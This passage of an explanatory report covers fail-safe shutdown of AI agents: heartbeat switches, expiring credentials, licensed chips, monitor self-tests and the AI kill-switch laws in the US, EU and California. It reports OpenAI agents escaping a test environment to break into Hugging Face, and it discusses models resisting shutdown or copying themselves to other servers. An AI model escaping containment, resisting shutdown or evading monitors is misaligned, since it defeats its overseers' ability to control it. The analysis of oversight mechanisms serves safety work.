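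The company's stop command has the same weakness, because it works only if a message gets through. The fail-safe alternative, as in Holtman's design, is to let agents send refunds only while permission keeps arriving. Suppose every refund passes through the proxy that adds the payment credential. The monitor sends the proxy a signed message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds, and the proxy stops sending refunds if it misses three in a row. If the monitor crashes, refunds stop within 30 seconds. This is a dead man's switch, like the pedal a train driver must keep pressed.

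Lost messages can also close the proxy when nothing is wrong. A year has 3,153,600 ten-second intervals. If the network loses 0.1% of messages, independently of each other, the expected number of spurious trips is

3,153,600 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.003 a year,

or one in about 300 years. But a network outage removes every message for as long as it lasts. Even if an outage of more than 30 seconds came only once in ten years, outages would still cause about 30 times as many spurious trips as independent losses. The company should therefore choose the number of misses by looking at how long its outages last. The last column of the table assumes a hijacked agent that sends $4,000 a minute.

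| Misses before the proxy closes | Spurious trips a year from independent losses | Outages that never cause a trip | Most the agent can send after the last heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,150 | none | $700 |
| 2 | 3 | under 10 seconds | $1,300 |
| 3 | 0.003 | under 20 seconds | $2,000 |
| 6 | almost none | under 50 seconds | $4,000 |
| 60 | almost none | under 590 seconds | $40,000 |

Six misses is the most that the company's one-minute limit for a stop allows.

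A heartbeat sent by a separate timer program may continue after the monitor has crashed, so the monitor should send each heartbeat itself, and only after reading fresh logs from every group of servers. A bug might also keep the proxy open without heartbeats. To check for that, staff can withhold heartbeats for a minute and then try to send a refund to an account the company controls.

Permissions that expire work on the same principle over a longer period. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Cutting the lifetime of payment tokens from an hour to five minutes would lower the maximum a leftover script could send after a stop from $240,000 to $20,000. However, 300 agents would then need 86,400 renewals a day, and all of them would lose access if the renewal service failed for more than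 five minutes. Expiry is fail-safe only for permission to act. If the credential behind the stop command expires, nobody can stop the agents, so that credential needs an alarm well before its end date.

### Chips that need a licence to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building this principle into AI chips. A security module would block a data-centre chip unless the chip had an up-to-date operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. One early use would be enforcing export controls. Many commercial chips already have much of the necessary hardware, but its designers did not typically plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps.

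Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why a regulator cannot simply send an "off" signal. The chips may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, which would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out.
2. The authorising body signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
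3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them, so a hidden failure in a few blocks would do little harm.

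The larger drawback is that every chip depends on the licensing service. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. But a chip could then run for days after a regulator decided to stop it. OpenAI's agents needed only three days to get from the public internet into Hugging Face, so such licences suit stolen or smuggled chips better than fast-moving incidents. The signing keys are also a shared weakness. Destroying every copy would stop the chips for good, and a thief with the keys could license any chip.

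### Turning a failure into an alarm

Fire alarms use supervised circuits so that a broken wire can be reported without evacuating the building. The control panel sends a small current along the detector wires and through a resistor at the far end. With 24 volts and 4,700 ohms, the current is about 5 milliamps. When a detector senses smoke, it connects a much smaller resistance across the wires, the current jumps, and the alarm sounds. If a wire breaks, the current drops to zero and the panel reports a fault. Without the resistor, the panel could not distinguish a broken wire from a building with no fire.

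The current tests only the wiring, so it stays at 5 milliamps even if a painter leaves a plastic cover on a smoke detector. The company can supervise its logs in a similar way by having a test agent on each group of servers write a harmless marker every minute. If it had done this, it would have known from the missing markers within minutes that a third of the logs had stopped arriving. The markers wouldn't test whether the monitor can recognise a dangerous refund, so the company would still need seeded tests.

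A watchdog timer detects a frozen program by counting down and restarting the computer at zero unless the program keeps resetting it. But a program can get stuck in a loop that includes the reset, and then the watchdog never acts. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, therefore suggest adding progress counters, which record how much work a component has done. They consider a component's own counters less trustworthy than counters kept elsewhere. If the model server recorded 300,000 agent actions yesterday and the monitor read 200,000, staff know that the monitor missed a third of them, even though it never froze.

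Many devices also test themselves when they start. A car's warning lights come on briefly with the ignition, so the driver can see that they work. The company's monitor could run on ten stored examples of dangerous refunds at each start and report an error if it missed one.

A self-test like this cannot detect a fault that develops later. At Buncefield, the switch's lever could drop after a successful test. A monitor that restarts twice a year also runs the test only twice a year. The test cannot detect faults outside the monitor, such as redirected logs or a dead pager, and it will miss a mistake the developers made in both the monitor and the test. For example, if they never considered that an agent might split one large refund into fifty small ones, neither the monitor's rules nor the test's ten examples will cover it.

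A component can work correctly and still not protect the system. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a watchdog or self-test on OpenAI's monitoring would have detected no fault, even though the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. An alarm for lost readiness would have to compare the runs that use tools with the runs being monitored, and report any tool-using run that is not monitored.

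According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring of models at least as capable as its Sol model during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Readiness alarms also take staff time, and they achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, as happened with Knight Capital's emails.

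### Using the emergency path every day

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically stop a model's unauthorised actions. OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. If it succeeds, ordinary use will no longer show whether the monitors can stop an action. Engineers can avoid this problem for some components by using them in routine operation.

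Recovery code, which puts a program back in order after a crash, is often unreliable because it rarely runs and is hard to test during development. Candea and Fox propose "crash-only" programs, which have no separate procedure for a clean shutdown. The only way to stop one is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run the recovery code, so the recovery code runs at every start. The off switch is entirely outside the program and uses none of its code, as when someone cuts the power.

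Crashing and restarting was also faster in an informal comparison, where Windows XP took 48 seconds to restart after a crash and 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart. However, a crash-only program must keep all its important data in separate stores, which can slow normal operation, and other programs must be able to cope when it is briefly unavailable.

The company could stop every agent with its stop command once a day, at a quiet hour, then restart them. If hidden failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, daily use would cut the average probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.00003 for faults that a routine stop exposes. Staff can do this as often as they like without being limited by the earlier calculation of the best test interval, which balanced hidden failures against time out of service, because the stop acts on the real agents and nobody has to redirect it. They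 should stop all 300 agents together, because stopping them one by one would not show whether the command can handle the full number. Each refund also needs a unique reference number so that the payment provider rejects a repeat.

Frequent restarts are practical only if they are quick and cause little disruption. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues built an auction website whose components could restart individually. With 500 simulated users on the site, they injected three faults, ten minutes apart. An average of 3,917 requests failed per recovery when they restarted the whole server program, compared with 78 when they restarted only the faulty components, a 98% reduction. Most components took about half a second to restart, while the server program took 19 seconds. The researchers chose the faults and adapted the website to suit the method, and they did not measure whether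 routine restarts uncover hidden faults.

A backup can also do routine work. If the older model takes over for the busiest hour each week, staff will find the queue that didn't show up in a ten-minute drill. Service will be worse during that hour. At 40 urgent requests a minute, a model that gets an extra 2% of answers wrong will give 48 more wrong answers a week. The company could choose a quieter hour, but then it wouldn't be testing the full load.

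Some emergencies never happen in routine work, so engineers cause them on purpose. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix does this in its live service. Its software has fallbacks, such as showing a list of popular films when the personalised list isn't available. Netflix's engineers have less confidence in these fallbacks because they run less often than normal code.

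In a typical experiment, the engineers disable the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. They do this for 1% of users, use another 1% as a control group, and compare how many people in each group can still start a video. Experiments run only during office hours, stop automatically if they affect customers too much, and together involve at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

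The experiments exposed timeouts with the wrong settings and services that mattered more than their owners had intended. In one case, a delay of about 900 milliseconds tied up all of a program's capacity for calling another service, so the program served only fallbacks for a while. Basiri and colleagues do not report whether outages became rarer. Their method also missed a failure. After an experiment had shown that Netflix could handle errors from one service, the company had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

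One to four engineers took about three years to build the platform, which is probably too much work for the invented company. But the company could cut three of its 300 agents off from the payment provider one weekday morning and check that the customers those agents serve still get help.

### Owners, bypasses and retests

Somebody has to keep these arrangements working. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from one vendor's survey. The simplest remedy is to name one owner for each dormant component, who must be able to give the date of its last full test. The owner also needs time for the work and a deputy during holidays.

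Staff sometimes have good reasons to switch a protection off, such as maintenance. Bypassing the stop command for 3.65 days a year adds 0.01 to its probability of failure on demand, as much as a year of hidden failures between tests. A bypass log should record what is off, who switched it off and why, what protects the system in the meantime, and when the bypass ends.

A bypass's end date works best if software enforces it. If the setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards for contractors had expired after seven days, the safeguards would have come back then unless someone had renewed the setting. But a bypass can expire during a repair and cause a spurious trip, so the system should warn the owner an hour before it expires.

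After each change, the owner should also repeat the tests that found faults in the past. OpenAI did this for its Astra model by rerunning the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that its testers had found in earlier rounds. It is also looking for new ones, since old jailbreaks reveal only known weaknesses. The company's five-minute check after each change serves the same purpose.

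### Stopping on any doubt

Engineers and managers disagree most about what to do when something might be wrong. If the system stops whenever there is doubt, a hidden failure has little time to do harm, but people lose a service they depend on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that work built around a model "could be disrupted overnight", and that an overly sensitive kill switch could cause economic harm.

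OpenAI tends to stop work, as in its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting by 18 August. OpenAI could accept this partly because the delay mainly affected its own research. It is somewhat more flexible with customers. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. OpenAI concedes that the checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defence against cyberattacks.

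The right choice depends on three quantities: the cost S of stopping, the harm H if the danger is real and the system keeps running, and the probability p that it is real. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × H > S.

If stopping all the company's agents for an hour costs $10,000, and ten hijacked agents could send $2.4 million in that time, stopping is worthwhile when more than about one alert in 240 is real. If the agents instead directed ambulances and had no backup, stopping them could lead to as many deaths as the danger itself, so the operators should do it only if the danger was very likely to be real.

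A broken safety component doesn't mean that an emergency is under way, so the response to it needs a separate calculation. If the company expects one demand a year, the chance of one in any given hour is 1 in 8,760. The expected loss from an hour without the monitor is therefore about $270, far less than the $10,000 it costs to stop everything. Holding back refunds while the agents keep answering questions might cost only $200 an hour, which would be worthwhile. The heartbeat in the earlier example does this by closing the payment proxy and leaving the agents running.

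This changes if nobody knows why the monitor failed, because an attacker with administrator rights might have switched it off. If even one in 100 unexplained failures has this cause, the expected loss is $24,000, and the company should stop every agent until staff find the reason.

Both sides can also reduce the disagreement by making stops less disruptive. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Faster recovery has a similar effect. Candea and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 24 servers could recover 23 times a year with full restarts, or 329 times with restarts of single components, and still fail no more than one request in a million. With the higher limit, operators can act on much weaker evidence and tolerate many unnecessary restarts.

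A working backup also makes a stop less disruptive. Barlet advises companies to avoid unnecessary dependence on a single AI provider, which also protects them if the provider shuts a model down. Where stopping is dangerous and no backup exists, as with an aircraft in flight, the system has to keep running and raise an alarm. Many other systems can run safely for a limited time with a protection out of order. Operating rules at US nuclear plants, for example, typically give staff a fixed time to repair a safety component before they must shut the reactor down. The company could likewise give its engineers four hours to repair the monitor, hold refunds in the meantime, and stop all the agents if the engineers miss the deadline.

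## What laws and standards require developers to show

The company's managers can drop its four-hour limit on monitor repairs whenever they choose, but a law can make such rules compulsory. In increasing order of strictness, a law can require a developer to have a shutdown mechanism, to demonstrate once that the mechanism works, or to let someone verify it repeatedly. If the mechanism's credential expires after the one-time demonstration, only repeated verification is likely to reveal the fault before an emergency.

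California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since the start of 2026, does not require shutdown, backup or tripwire components. Large developers must publish frameworks for managing incidents and catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets government bodies check their claims. If a developer's framework promises a monthly shutdown test, officials can ask about the results, but the law doesn't require the developer to promise one.

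### A duty to have a shutdown mechanism

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would go further. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The invented company only uses such models, so the duty would fall on its provider.

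Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these operators to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference, the process by which a model produces its answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or uses that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Because the bill requires operators to "maintain" the stop capability, an operator whose stop credential has expired is in violation and could owe up to $2 million for each day. But the bill requires no periodic test and sets no time limit for a stop. The only check it requires comes after the Secretary has ordered an operator to act in an emergency and the operator has confirmed that it did, so officials would not learn of a broken switch until the emergency. They must verify the operator's confirmation through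 an audit, an inspection or the system's own records.

Under a further clause, a technical defect is not a violation if someone corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Suppose a credential expires on 1 March and the operator notices on 1 December. The violation has lasted 275 days and could cost the operator $550 million, but the operator owes nothing if it renews the credential by 31 December.

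A good argument for this clause is that without it, an operator that ran its first test in December would produce the evidence for its own fine, so its lawyers might advise against testing. But an operator that never tests gets the same protection, because its 30 days don't begin until somebody discovers the fault, which may not happen until the switch fails.

The clause may also be broader than its drafters intended. It applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, which carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Read literally, it would excuse an operator that failed to obey an emergency order because of an expired credential, if the operator renewed the credential within 30 days. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could rule it out by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

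Operators would also have little reason to disclose a hidden failure. They must report a "covered incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction and loss of control, not a broken switch. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an operator would not have to report that its model resisted shutdown in a drill.

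That exception could matter in a real emergency too, because the Secretary can order a shutdown only after a covered incident occurs. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. But OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so it may not have been written with such a case in mind.

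The Secretary could fill some of these gaps with later rules that set a maximum interval between tests and a time limit for a stop, and require operators to keep records of both. The rules could also reward testing by excusing a defect only if the operator found it in a scheduled test. Opponents might object that Congress asked for a capability and never mentioned tests, particularly since the bill makes its technical standards for shutdown voluntary. The Secretary's power to investigate and demand documents has a clearer legal basis, and officials could use it to ask for test records before any emergency.

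In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. A News reports that developers would decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul objected, which blocked the attempt without a vote on the bill itself. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026.

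### A duty to demonstrate that it works

The European Union's AI Act requires more before a product reaches the market, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires robustness, which providers "may" achieve through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional.

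Before selling a high-risk system, providers must also test it against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. A provider must therefore decide what counts as a successful stop before testing one, as the company did in its specification. For most stand-alone systems, however, the provider assesses its own compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The company's refund agents would probably not count as high-risk.

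A single demonstration also becomes weaker evidence as the system changes. The EU requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a stop button can also fail because a credential has expired, which is not a modification. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, but this would reveal the fault only if the monitoring covered the stop button.

### A duty to keep verifying it

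California's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2026. They would also have had to maintain the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, after fierce opposition from several of the largest developers.

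If he had signed the bill, developers would have had to arrange their first audits in the year of the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear whether such an audit would have revealed a broken switch, because the bill required an audit of compliance, and an auditor can do much of that by reading documents. An auditor who reads a correct description of the shutdown procedure could easily miss that a credential has expired.

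California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked state agencies and experts whether the law should require developers of frontier models to build a kill switch and have an independent organisation check its efficacy "on an ongoing basis". A proof test measures efficacy, so an auditor could not establish it from paperwork alone. The order only asked for advice on whether such a law would be feasible and effective, and did not require anyone to build a switch.

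The advice came on 16 November in a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Accounts of what it would have developers show differ in strength:

- The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down.
- CalMatters writes that developers would have to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies".
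- Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news article, reports that independent bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to make sure that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

A developer could satisfy the first two descriptions with one successful test, but not the third. Periodic testing also fits better with the rest of the proposal. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

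Al Bayan adds that the procedures would cover restricting access, halting training runs and disabling autonomous agents, and that developers would have to plan them with their cloud providers. This describes a shutdown more accurately than the term "kill switch" does, because an agent's leftover scripts can run on a cloud provider's machines after the developer has cut off the model.

The report is not binding unless the legislature turns it into law. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. The verifiers may take longer to put in place, since Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations applying for the role.

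It is still unclear how often such verifiers would test. A verifier who visits once a year sees only one version of a system that changes 200 times a year. It would be more useful if developers ran a short test after every change and the verifier checked their records and repeated a sample of the tests without notice. It is also unclear who would pay the verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to developers, and that the state should be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence.

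Safety engineers in other industries have long had to test safety systems repeatedly. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires operators to proof-test the entire safety system, from the sensors to the final valves, following a written procedure. Operators set the test interval by calculating the probability of failure on demand. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the international standards bodies' document on functional safety and AI, is less specific. It describes methods and risks but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

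The table applies each text to a stop credential that expires in March.

| Text | Status in November 2026 | Main duty | What could reveal the fault before an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework | Tests that the developer chooses to run |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, fast track blocked | Have a kill switch | Tests that the developer chooses to run |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Maintain a shutdown capability | An official investigation, or tests under later rules |
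| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Build in a stop and test before sale | The provider's monitoring, if it includes the stop |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Maintain a full shutdown, with yearly audits | An audit in which someone tries the switch |
| California's November report | Recommendation | Have shutdown procedures that outsiders verify | The next periodic test |

None of the duties in the table limits spurious trips. A developer could meet them all with a switch that works perfectly in tests but cuts off service to a million customers by mistake twice a year.

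### Who may order a stop

A working shutdown switch doesn't help if nobody has the authority or duty to use it. Perez's figures in *The Law of Stop* imply that the missing element was legal in about 780 of 1,213 recorded AI incidents and technical in about 190. If those proportions are right, clearer legal powers would have helped in about four times as many cases as better switches.

Together, these cases make up about 80% of the incidents Perez examined, but the share of all AI systems that lack a stop is probably lower. A system that someone halts in time may do no harm and never be recorded as an incident, so systems without a stop are overrepresented. The split between legal and technical causes also depends on judgment, because one incident can have both. For example, an operator with no duty to stop a system has little reason to build a good way to stop it.

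Lawmakers disagree about who should have the power to shut down an AI system. Kennedy would leave it with developers, while Lieu's bill gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security once an incident has occurred. An operator can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but has to obey the order in the meantime.

The proposal in California's report would let the state act earlier, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. CalMatters writes that the power would apply when a developer refuses to contain a system. UA.News reports that an order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate each order and update its safety guidance,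 so each real use of the power would also serve as a test.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists a "power to stop" and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British regulation.

### Objections to a compulsory switch

Paul objected in the Senate that a broad mandate would apply to far more than the systems that worry people. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He wanted Congress to understand the technology first and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

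The objection is only partly right about Lieu's bill. A doctor's practice is far below the $500 million threshold, but if it uses software built on a covered model, an order to shut down that model could also stop the software. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't require the doctor to have a backup, and one order might disable both the software and a backup that runs on the same provider's models.

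Another objection is that a shutdown switch may not reach the most worrying copies of a model. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledge how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers. A developer can pass every shutdown test on its own machines and still have no control over a copy on someone else's. This is a reason to state clearly what a test covers, but not a reason to skip testing the systems a developer hosts, which include those that escaped in July.

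A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But CalMatters notes that developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so a failed shutdown test stays private. If developers had to report those failures too, lawmakers could find out how often shutdown switches fail without waiting for an emergency.
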